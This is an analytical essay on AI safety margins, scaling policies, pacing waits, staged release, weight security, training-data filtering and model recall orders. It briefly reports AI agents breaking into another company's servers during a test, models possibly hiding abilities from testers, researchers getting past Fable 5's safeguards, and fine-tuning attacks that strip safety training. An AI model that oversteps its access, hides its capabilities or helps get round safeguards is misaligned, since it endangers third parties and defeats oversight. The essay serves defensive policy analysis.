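Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so a method that gets the same result from half the computation counts as a doubling. Suppose effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ a year, and $t$ months pass between the last reassuring test and the moment when growth actually stops. If the tests may also understate the model's level by a factor of $u$, the margin has to be at least

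$$M = u \cdot g^{t/12}.$$

Suppose a developer tests every three months, then needs one month to find a problem and another to respond, for a total delay of five months. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the overshoot during that delay is $10^{5/12}$, or about 2.6-fold. Allowing for a twofold measurement error raises the margin to about 5.2-fold, so the developer should stop at about a fifth of the level it believes dangerous. If compute grows a hundredfold a year, the overshoot is 6.8-fold and the margin about 13.6-fold. These figures are only illustrative, because delays differ between developers and nobody knows where the dangerous level lies.

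Testing more often reduces the margin only up to a point, because finding and fixing a problem still takes two months. Even with continuous tests, the margin would have to be 2.9-fold at tenfold growth and 4.3-fold at hundredfold growth. A true hold point, like a plateau in a reactor's start-up, removes the need to allow for those two months. If an AI developer stopped all progress at each test until it had dealt with the result, the margin would only have to cover measurement error and growth during the three months between tests, which comes to 3.6-fold at the slower rate and 6.3-fold at the faster one.

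Tenfold and hundredfold growth in effective compute roughly match one year's growth under low and high estimates of how fast algorithms improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year. If developers also use four times as much computation each year, effective compute grows 12- to 16-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that algorithms improve 16- to 60-fold a year, which would make the total 64- to 240-fold. But that estimate measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing level of ability falls. It probably overstates the leaders' pace, because followers can copy and distil.

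The same formula works for measured abilities. METR tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, so five months of delay again mean a 2.6-fold overshoot. For measurement error, ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic mistake in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying the two factors gives a 6-fold margin, so a developer that wanted to stop before its models could do 120-hour tasks would have to stop at a measured horizon of 20 hours.

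The error in measuring a model's abilities may also be growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A developer that keeps the same safety margin while its tests become less accurate is taking more risk each year.

### What irreversibility adds

The calculation so far does not account for whether the developer can undo the step. Suppose a model turns out to do $10 million of damage a month. If the model is hosted and the developer withdraws it after two months, the damage is $20 million. If the weights are public and copies stay useful for 36 months, the damage is $360 million, or 18 times as much.

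Write $p$ for the probability that the model is harmful, $h$ for the damage per month and $T$ for the number of months it continues. If society will accept an expected loss of at most $B$ in return for the model's benefits, then

$$p \le \frac{B}{hT}.$$

The acceptable probability is therefore 18 times lower for the published model. If $B$ is $3.6 million, for example, the acceptable probability is 18 percent for the hosted model and 1 percent for the published one.

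A stricter limit on the probability of failure also requires a wider margin. Suppose the twofold error is typical, so that the true level is within a factor of two of the measured level about two-thirds of the time, and that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. At tenfold growth, the 5.2-fold margin then fails about 16 percent of the time, which meets the 18 percent limit for the hosted model but not the 1 percent limit for the published one. To meet the 1 percent limit, the developer has to allow for a fivefold error, which raises the margin to about 13-fold.

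Making the margin two and a half times as wide seems a moderate change for an 18-fold reduction in risk. But that reduction assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which makes large ones very rare. In real tests, if the testers never find the prompt that brings out an ability, or the model hides it, the result can be wrong by far more than a factor of five.

The factor of 18 depends on how the damage develops over time. The table varies one assumption at a time.

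| Assumption | Damage from the published model, as a multiple of damage from the hosted one |
|---|---|
| Damage continues at a constant rate | 18 |
| Damage halves every six months as defenders adapt | About 5 |
| Equally capable open models appear after nine months anyway | 4.5 |
| The hosted model has a 10 percent chance of leaking before its withdrawal | About 7 |
| Damage starts at zero and rises steadily as copies spread | 324 |
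| Nearly all the damage happens in the first two months | About 1 |

For a model that finds flaws in software, a multiple near 5 seems most realistic, because people gradually fix the flaws. Damage from image generators used to make abuse material may well grow as copies spread. The chance of harm can also differ, since strangers can remove a published model's safeguards.

The multiple of about 1 is the least reassuring. If the hosted model could help somebody start an epidemic within weeks, withdrawing it after two months would be too late, so it would need a limit as strict as the published model's. The comparison also doesn't account for harm so large that no benefit could make up for it.

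### The intervals that developers promised

Developers once wrote such intervals into their policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, published in May 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The company also promised early-warning tests that would leave an "adequate safety buffer" before a model reached a critical capability level, the point at which the company believed the model could pose a severe risk.

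The formula gives an idea of how large an adequate buffer would have been. If effective compute can grow sixfold before the next test, finding and fixing a problem takes two more months, and the tests may be wrong by a factor of two, the buffer has to be 17.6-fold when effective compute grows tenfold a year. It is this large because a sixfold increase takes more than nine months at that rate. At hundredfold growth a year, the buffer rises only to about 26-fold, because the tests come twice as often. With a fixed three-month interval, the same change in pace raises the buffer from 5.2-fold to 13.6-fold. An interval set in multiples of effective compute adjusts automatically to a change of pace, provided that effective compute is a good measure of ability.

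Neither company kept its original scheme. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its three-month interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed tests. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still required a model without stronger safeguards to be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but it left the company's staff to judge how wide that safety margin should be.

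The 2026 versions rely more on disclosure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, centers on a roadmap of planned safety work and regular Risk Reports, with provisions for outside review. The announcement of the new policy, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, says the reports will appear every three to six months. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it rises 1.8- to 3.2-fold between reports. If it grows hundredfold a year, it rises 3.2- to 10-fold. The company also tests models between reports, so its staff may have more current information than the public.

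GovAI, an AI policy research centre, partly defends the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It argues that a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it won't follow in practice, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI has a point, because a rule that a company drops when it becomes inconvenient provides little margin. But outsiders could at least check whether Anthropic had tested after a fourfold increase, and it is much harder to check whether a model is sufficiently far from danger. Anthropic made this somewhat easier in April by allowing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request external reviews of the reports.

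In early 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its numerical testing intervals with a promise to test its strongest models regularly. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. Since April 2026, the company has also used "tracked capability levels" in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review, welcomes the new levels but finds that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

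### When progress speeds up

Fixed calendar intervals become less useful when progress accelerates, and in November 2026 OpenAI published evidence that progress had accelerated. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

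In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, or 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend.

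If the sevenfold figure is right, three months between tests now cover as much improvement in loss as 21 months did before. To keep the steps as small as before, a developer would have to test every 13 days, or every 9 to 23 days over METR's range. Few developers could do that properly, since thorough testing of a single model can take weeks.

But the loss may not have been falling at a normal pace before 2026. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then caught up by applying the accumulated research all at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It also mentions, but doubts, a concern that the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement.

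A rough calculation supports gw's explanation. Researchers often describe loss with a scaling law,

$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is effective compute, $E$ is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants. As long as $L - E$ changes little, the loss can fall 7.1 times as fast only if the logarithm of $C$ grows 7.1 times as fast. Growth by a factor of $g$ a year then becomes growth by a factor of $g^{7.1}$. If OpenAI's effective compute in pretraining had been growing tenfold a year, it would now have to be growing more than ten-millionfold, which is absurd. If it had only been doubling, it would now be growing about 137-fold. That is still extremely fast, but a company that is catching up after two poor years might manage it for a while.

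Other measures show a smaller acceleration or none. Techkoll reports that two broad indexes of ability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no acceleration at that time. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, which can raise their test scores without much change in loss. METR did find that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence.

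Even a 1.9-fold acceleration would call for a much larger margin. If each point on such an index takes the same multiple of effective compute, tenfold annual growth becomes $10^{1.9}$, or about 79-fold. The five-month margin then rises from 5.2-fold to more than 12-fold. A developer can therefore conclude that a margin it chose in 2025 is now too small, even if it doesn't believe the sevenfold figure.

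### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei's proposed speed limit is a wait between finishing a model and using it to build the next one (quoted in full in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days and apply only to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". A qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

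In the example where finding and fixing a problem takes two months, a 60-day wait would be just long enough, but the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would be too short. In July 2026, 18 days passed between the first commands that OpenAI's agents ran on Hugging Face's servers and the shutdown of the last checkpoint from the same family, so a 14-day wait would have ended before that shutdown. However, such a wait would not have prevented the break-in, because it restricts the use of a model for research and those agents were taking a test.

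Amodei describes the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". The comparison is imperfect because AI research can continue without the newest model, while a chain reaction below prompt criticality can't continue without its late neutrons. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that researchers would keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse. In the model of AI progress they used, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37.

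Lifland, whose group developed that model, gets similar results. Waits of 60 to 90 days delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. With a 14-day wait, the delays are about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. All these results are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume the wait applies to every incremental improvement, which is stricter than the proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded the proposal, Amodei hoped pacing might gain an extra year or two.

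Häggström reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. If it takes six more generations of Claude to get from the start of rapid self-improvement to a dangerous level, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. That would be enough time to study some alarming results, but hardly enough to invent a new way of controlling AI.

Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In Lifland's model, this amounts to a delay of only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. But the postponement did lead to safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic will extend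 the postponement if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. This condition makes the postponement closer to a reactor's hold point than the 14-day wait is, although Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the condition.

A fixed wait also has the same weakness as a fixed interval between tests. During a 60-day wait for the newest model, effective compute elsewhere in the company can rise 1.5-fold if it is growing tenfold a year, and 2.1-fold if it is growing a hundredfold a year. The agency's power to lengthen the wait may therefore matter more than its initial length.

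### Compute is a poor guide to danger

These calculations all measure progress in effective compute or something close to it, but neither effective compute nor pretraining loss predicts dangerous abilities well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, so a developer tracking only loss would have missed the increase in capability score from 127 to 149. Much of that increase came from reinforcement learning.

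Developers disagree about how serious this is. OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that they adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but warned that a limit based on loss would miss reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic was also concerned that such a limit would give laboratories an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could find better ways to train while waiting to cross a limit.

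Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, made the more basic objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. If he is right, a developer can keep an exact fivefold safety margin and still have set the threshold in the wrong place.

For that reason, developers should probably base the margin on the abilities they fear, such as how far a model gets through a simulated break-in, and use compute and loss mainly to decide when to test. These tests can miss abilities too. Developers can easily monitor loss, compute and the amount of reinforcement learning, and a jump in any of them is a sign that the last test results may be out of date.

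### Other developers' steps

A developer can take small steps and keep a wide margin while its competitors do neither. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* says that some of the company's safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published such policies, but each company writes its own rules and can change them.

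A country's lead over its competitors also limits how long it can wait. On recent estimates, Chinese models trail the best American ones by about four to nine months. Waiting Gould and Bostock's 126 days, a little over four months, would use up the whole lead on the lowest estimate and about half on the highest. The loss might be smaller, because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new American models to learn from.

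Lifland and Amodei draw opposite conclusions from this. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and wants American law to set the pace. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. Lifland would therefore pause now and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If those talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

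How much a developer achieves by acting alone depends on the kind of harm. A wide safety margin can keep the developer's own agents from breaking into another company's servers, whatever its competitors do. It protects much less against people who want to misuse AI, because they can choose the most capable published model, whose developer may have kept no margin.

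## Can AI steps be made easier to undo?

The simplest way to keep a step reversible is to change the order in which people get access, so that the developer starts with the steps it can reverse.

### How staged release changed its meaning

When OpenAI released GPT-2 over nine months in 2019, "staged release" meant publishing the weights of weaker versions before stronger ones. A year later, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through its own servers, at first to people on a waiting list, which it dropped in November 2021. Staged release now usually means giving a few people access to a model and then expanding access to more. The developer can reverse each expansion because the weights stay on its servers.

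Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. It shared the model with companies such as Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase, and with more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that defenders would have a head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, when the company invited about 150 more organisations to join. Any flaws repaired during the head start stay repaired even if the model later leaks.

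On June 9 Anthropic released its next model in two forms. The public got Fable 5, which has filters that block risky requests, and a small group of vetted partners got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same division for the latest version, with separate application routes for security teams and life scientists. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse, which some customers will dislike.

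A restricted stage tests only what its users happen to try, and vetted security teams don't use a model the way criminals or lonely teenagers do. Even heavy testing misses things. Anthropic, government testers and outside firms spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Within three days of the launch, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of the safeguards.

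Engineers are also looking for an option between hosting a model and publishing it. Casper and colleagues describe split deployment, in which part of the model runs on the user's machine and the rest stays on the developer's server. The developer can then disable every copy by shutting down the server. But attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small, and exchanging data between the two parts for every token is slow. Another idea is to publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, fewer than the smallest version of GPT-2 has.

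### Keeping the weights from being stolen

A developer can take back access to a model only while nobody has stolen its weights. The usual framework for protecting weights comes from the research institute RAND, where Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels in 2024. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct attack methods.

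One defence against theft is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabit per second instead of one gigabit, copying a terabyte takes about 93 days instead of 2.2 hours, which gives the company more time to notice. The model can still answer questions, because text takes up little data. At about 32 bits per token, a one-megabit connection carries about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for about 600 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens per second each. The limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

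Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, as part of stricter security for Claude Opus 4. The company said the new measures were not meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. That year, Google DeepMind recommended security in line with RAND's level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Neither commitment reaches level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first draft of a detailed standard for that level, appeared only in May 2026. It stresses that the rules must let researchers stay productive.

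Governments have mostly asked for adequate security without naming a RAND level. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. A voluntary code of practice adds detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. In the United States, Anthropic has offered to work with its competitors and the government towards a shared voluntary standard.

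Even perfect security for the weights would leave the developer's know-how exposed. The methods behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them. Some methods can be explained in a short conversation, whereas stealing the weights requires moving a huge file.

### Models that never learned the dangerous part

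A developer can't reverse the release of a model, but it can try to make the release less harmful. So far, leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked best. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text. For the strictest version, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list connected with dangerous biology. This removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training, many of them harmless. For a less strict version, they used a small classifier to check the suspicious documents in the final phase and let the harmless ones back in. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

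Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the standard test of this kind of biology, so the researchers measured the models' knowledge without the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of hostile training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the researchers had removed. Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' performance on unrelated subjects. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, says filtering is more than ten times as effective against such attacks as defences added after training.

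But the attack was small. It took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost a little over $100 to rent, and used about 1/1,800 of the text in the original training. A well-funded attacker could continue for much longer, though finding suitable text might be harder than paying for the chips.

The researchers added circuit breaking to stop filtered models from using dangerous information in a prompt. This method trains a model so that harmful text disrupts its internal activity. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking failed to answer biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of defences worked when an attacker first retrained the model and then supplied the text. The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, but this often raised their scores on the real questions.

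Training methods designed to resist tampering have held up less well than filtering. Researchers often report that a new method withstands thousands of examples of hostile training, but Casper and colleagues find that even the best withstand only several hundred steps when outside teams test them. Circuit breaking on its own failed quickly when the Deep Ignorance team trained the model further on harmless Wikipedia articles. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge. Casper and colleagues also question whether withstanding thousands of steps would make much difference, since an attacker may be able to run them in minutes for tens of dollars.

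Filtering training data seems to work for whole fields of science. It works less well for attitudes, such as willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up again from a few examples. Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering can also fail for reasons nobody notices until the end of a long training run.

Where filtering does work, it can make publishing worthwhile. In the earlier two-period example, a model with a 20 percent chance of being harmful was worth $-4$ if the developer published it at once. If filtering halved that chance, publishing would be worth $20 - 120 \times 0.1 = 8$. The developer still couldn't take the model back, so it would have to be confident that filtering had halved the risk.

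### Preparing to withdraw a model

A hosted model is easy to switch off, but a company may hesitate if doing so would hurt its customers. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes that developers prepare for this before they release a model. It lists five kinds of correction: blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. A developer that has prepared only for shutdown will be slower to act, because stopping a spammer would also cut off every other user, including any hospitals that use the model.

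To prepare, the developer decides in advance what evidence will trigger a correction and who has the authority to order it. It monitors the model for that evidence and rehearses the response. It also agrees with customers in dangerous fields on a fallback, which may be an older model, ordinary software or a person. Contracts should allow the developer to withdraw the model. When it does, it should notify everyone who depends on the model, starting with the customers for whom a failure would be most dangerous. The proposal concedes that in some fields, such as the control of nuclear weapons, it may be safer not to rely on AI than to rely on a fallback.

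O'Brien and colleagues noted that companies had pulled models quickly before. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. The researchers worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw a model once other businesses had built products on it. OpenAI's slow withdrawal of GPT-4o suggests that this worry was justified.

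The withdrawal of Fable 5 was a larger test. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026, three days after the model's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was removing access for everyone, and described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it couldn't block only foreign nationals. Customers got no notice, but they could switch to the company's other models, which kept working.

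The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The company can now restrict one ability without withdrawing the rest of the model, much as the 2023 proposal recommended.

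No leading developer appears to have adopted the whole proposal, but several have adopted parts of it. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch around the clock for reports of broken safeguards. OpenAI has its 30-minute rule for severe alerts. Since 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they will respond to critical safety incidents. Customers commonly get notice of ordinary retirements. Google Cloud, for example, tells them that it will not retire Fable 5 before June 8, 2027. But no developer seems to have publicly committed to evidence that would make it withdraw a popular model against its own commercial interest.

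### What a recall order can reach

A government may want to force an unwilling developer to withdraw a model. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, as it currently stands, allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine. Before making a request, the Commission can open a dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers suitable safety measures, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

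These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and include fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission says it will normally start with technical talks and use its stronger powers if those fail. The rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Withdrawing a model from that market need not affect users elsewhere.

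The US government used export controls to get Fable 5 withdrawn much faster. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described it as an escalation in the use of such controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

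Anthropic objected to the process but supports giving the government this kind of power, as Amodei did in his June essay. In its statement, the company asks for a legal process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". The June order fell well short of that standard. The letter gave no specific reason, and Anthropic says the evidence it heard concerned a narrow way around the safeguards. Every other model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same attack demonstration as Fable 5. The order therefore removed a model from the market, but the ability that had caused the alarm remained widely available.

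Still, the order reached every authorised user of Fable 5 within hours, because Anthropic controlled access to the weights. It would have achieved far less if the weights had been published. The AI Act's *Article 3* defines withdrawal of an AI system as preventing its supply, and recall as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. Those definitions cover finished systems, but they show what an order to recall a model would have to accomplish. The developer of an open model can withdraw it but can't recall it, even under threat of a fine.

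A government could also order companies that store the copies, such as Hugging Face, to remove them, and order cloud providers not to run them. O'Brien and colleagues note that companies that supply computing power may have unusual leverage. Such orders might end most use of a model that needs eight specialised chips, because it mostly runs in data centres, but they would have almost no effect on a model that fits on a laptop.

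Suppose recall orders end 95 percent of a model's use. They would probably prevent about 95 percent of the harm from bad medical advice given by accident. The harm from attacks on computer networks may fall much less, because the attackers will try hardest to keep using the model. For models that criminals want, a government can achieve much more by blocking publication than by ordering a recall afterwards.

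### Who holds the switch

Whoever can recall a model can also take it away from everyone else, which supporters of open weights see as a strong reason to publish them. Casper and colleagues list decentralisation of power among the benefits of open models, and the UK AI Security Institute says they reduce market concentration. The restricted release of Mythos Preview had the opposite effect, because Anthropic chose which organisations got the model, and the first were mostly large American companies.

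The June order illustrates the objection. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and in practice people all over the world lost access because of a government that most of them couldn't vote for. UC Today's *Why the US Restricted Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* questions the motive. The government had access to the model during months of closed testing but acted only after the public launch, and it had clashed with Anthropic in February over safeguards against mass domestic surveillance. The order may just have been a hasty reaction to the Amazon report, but the public can't tell if the government doesn't have to give its reasons. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

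Publishing the weights would spread this power, but unevenly, because whoever owns the most chips can run the most copies. An intelligence service could use the same model far more than a village clinic could.

A developer can also keep a model recallable for a limited time. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness, in which a developer opens a model further as it shows that doing so is safe. For example, it could publish the weights once defenders have fixed the flaws the model can find, or once open models from other companies can do the same things. Waiting until then keeps recall possible when it matters most. But the developer profits from the delay and can usually find another reason to extend it, so somebody else should set the conditions.

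The objection is hardest to answer for a model far ahead of all others. Whoever controls such a model might use it to gain a lasting political or military advantage, which could be as hard to undo as publication. But publishing it would give the same abilities to every government and criminal group with enough chips. When the lead over open models is only months, as it is now, temporary control seems the smaller risk. For a model many years ahead, neither choice looks safe, and people should settle who will control it before anyone trains it.

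Governments and companies can reduce the danger by dividing the authority to stop a model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams point to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to halt production. Suppose a developer, a regulator and an independent board each have a 30 percent chance of missing a real danger and a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm, and their errors are independent. If any one of them can suspend the model, all three miss a real danger $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$ of the time, but the chance of a false suspension is 14 percent. If two have to agree, the chance of a false suspension falls to 0.7 percent, but the three bodies fail to act on a real danger 22 percent of the time.

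It makes sense to let any one of the developer, the regulator and the board order a short suspension, because the developer can restore access afterwards, as Anthropic did in July. Banning a model permanently, erasing its weights or publishing them should require agreement among them, because a mistake would be much harder to correct. This arrangement won't help if the three aren't really independent, for example because the same government appoints the regulator and the board and is the developer's largest customer.
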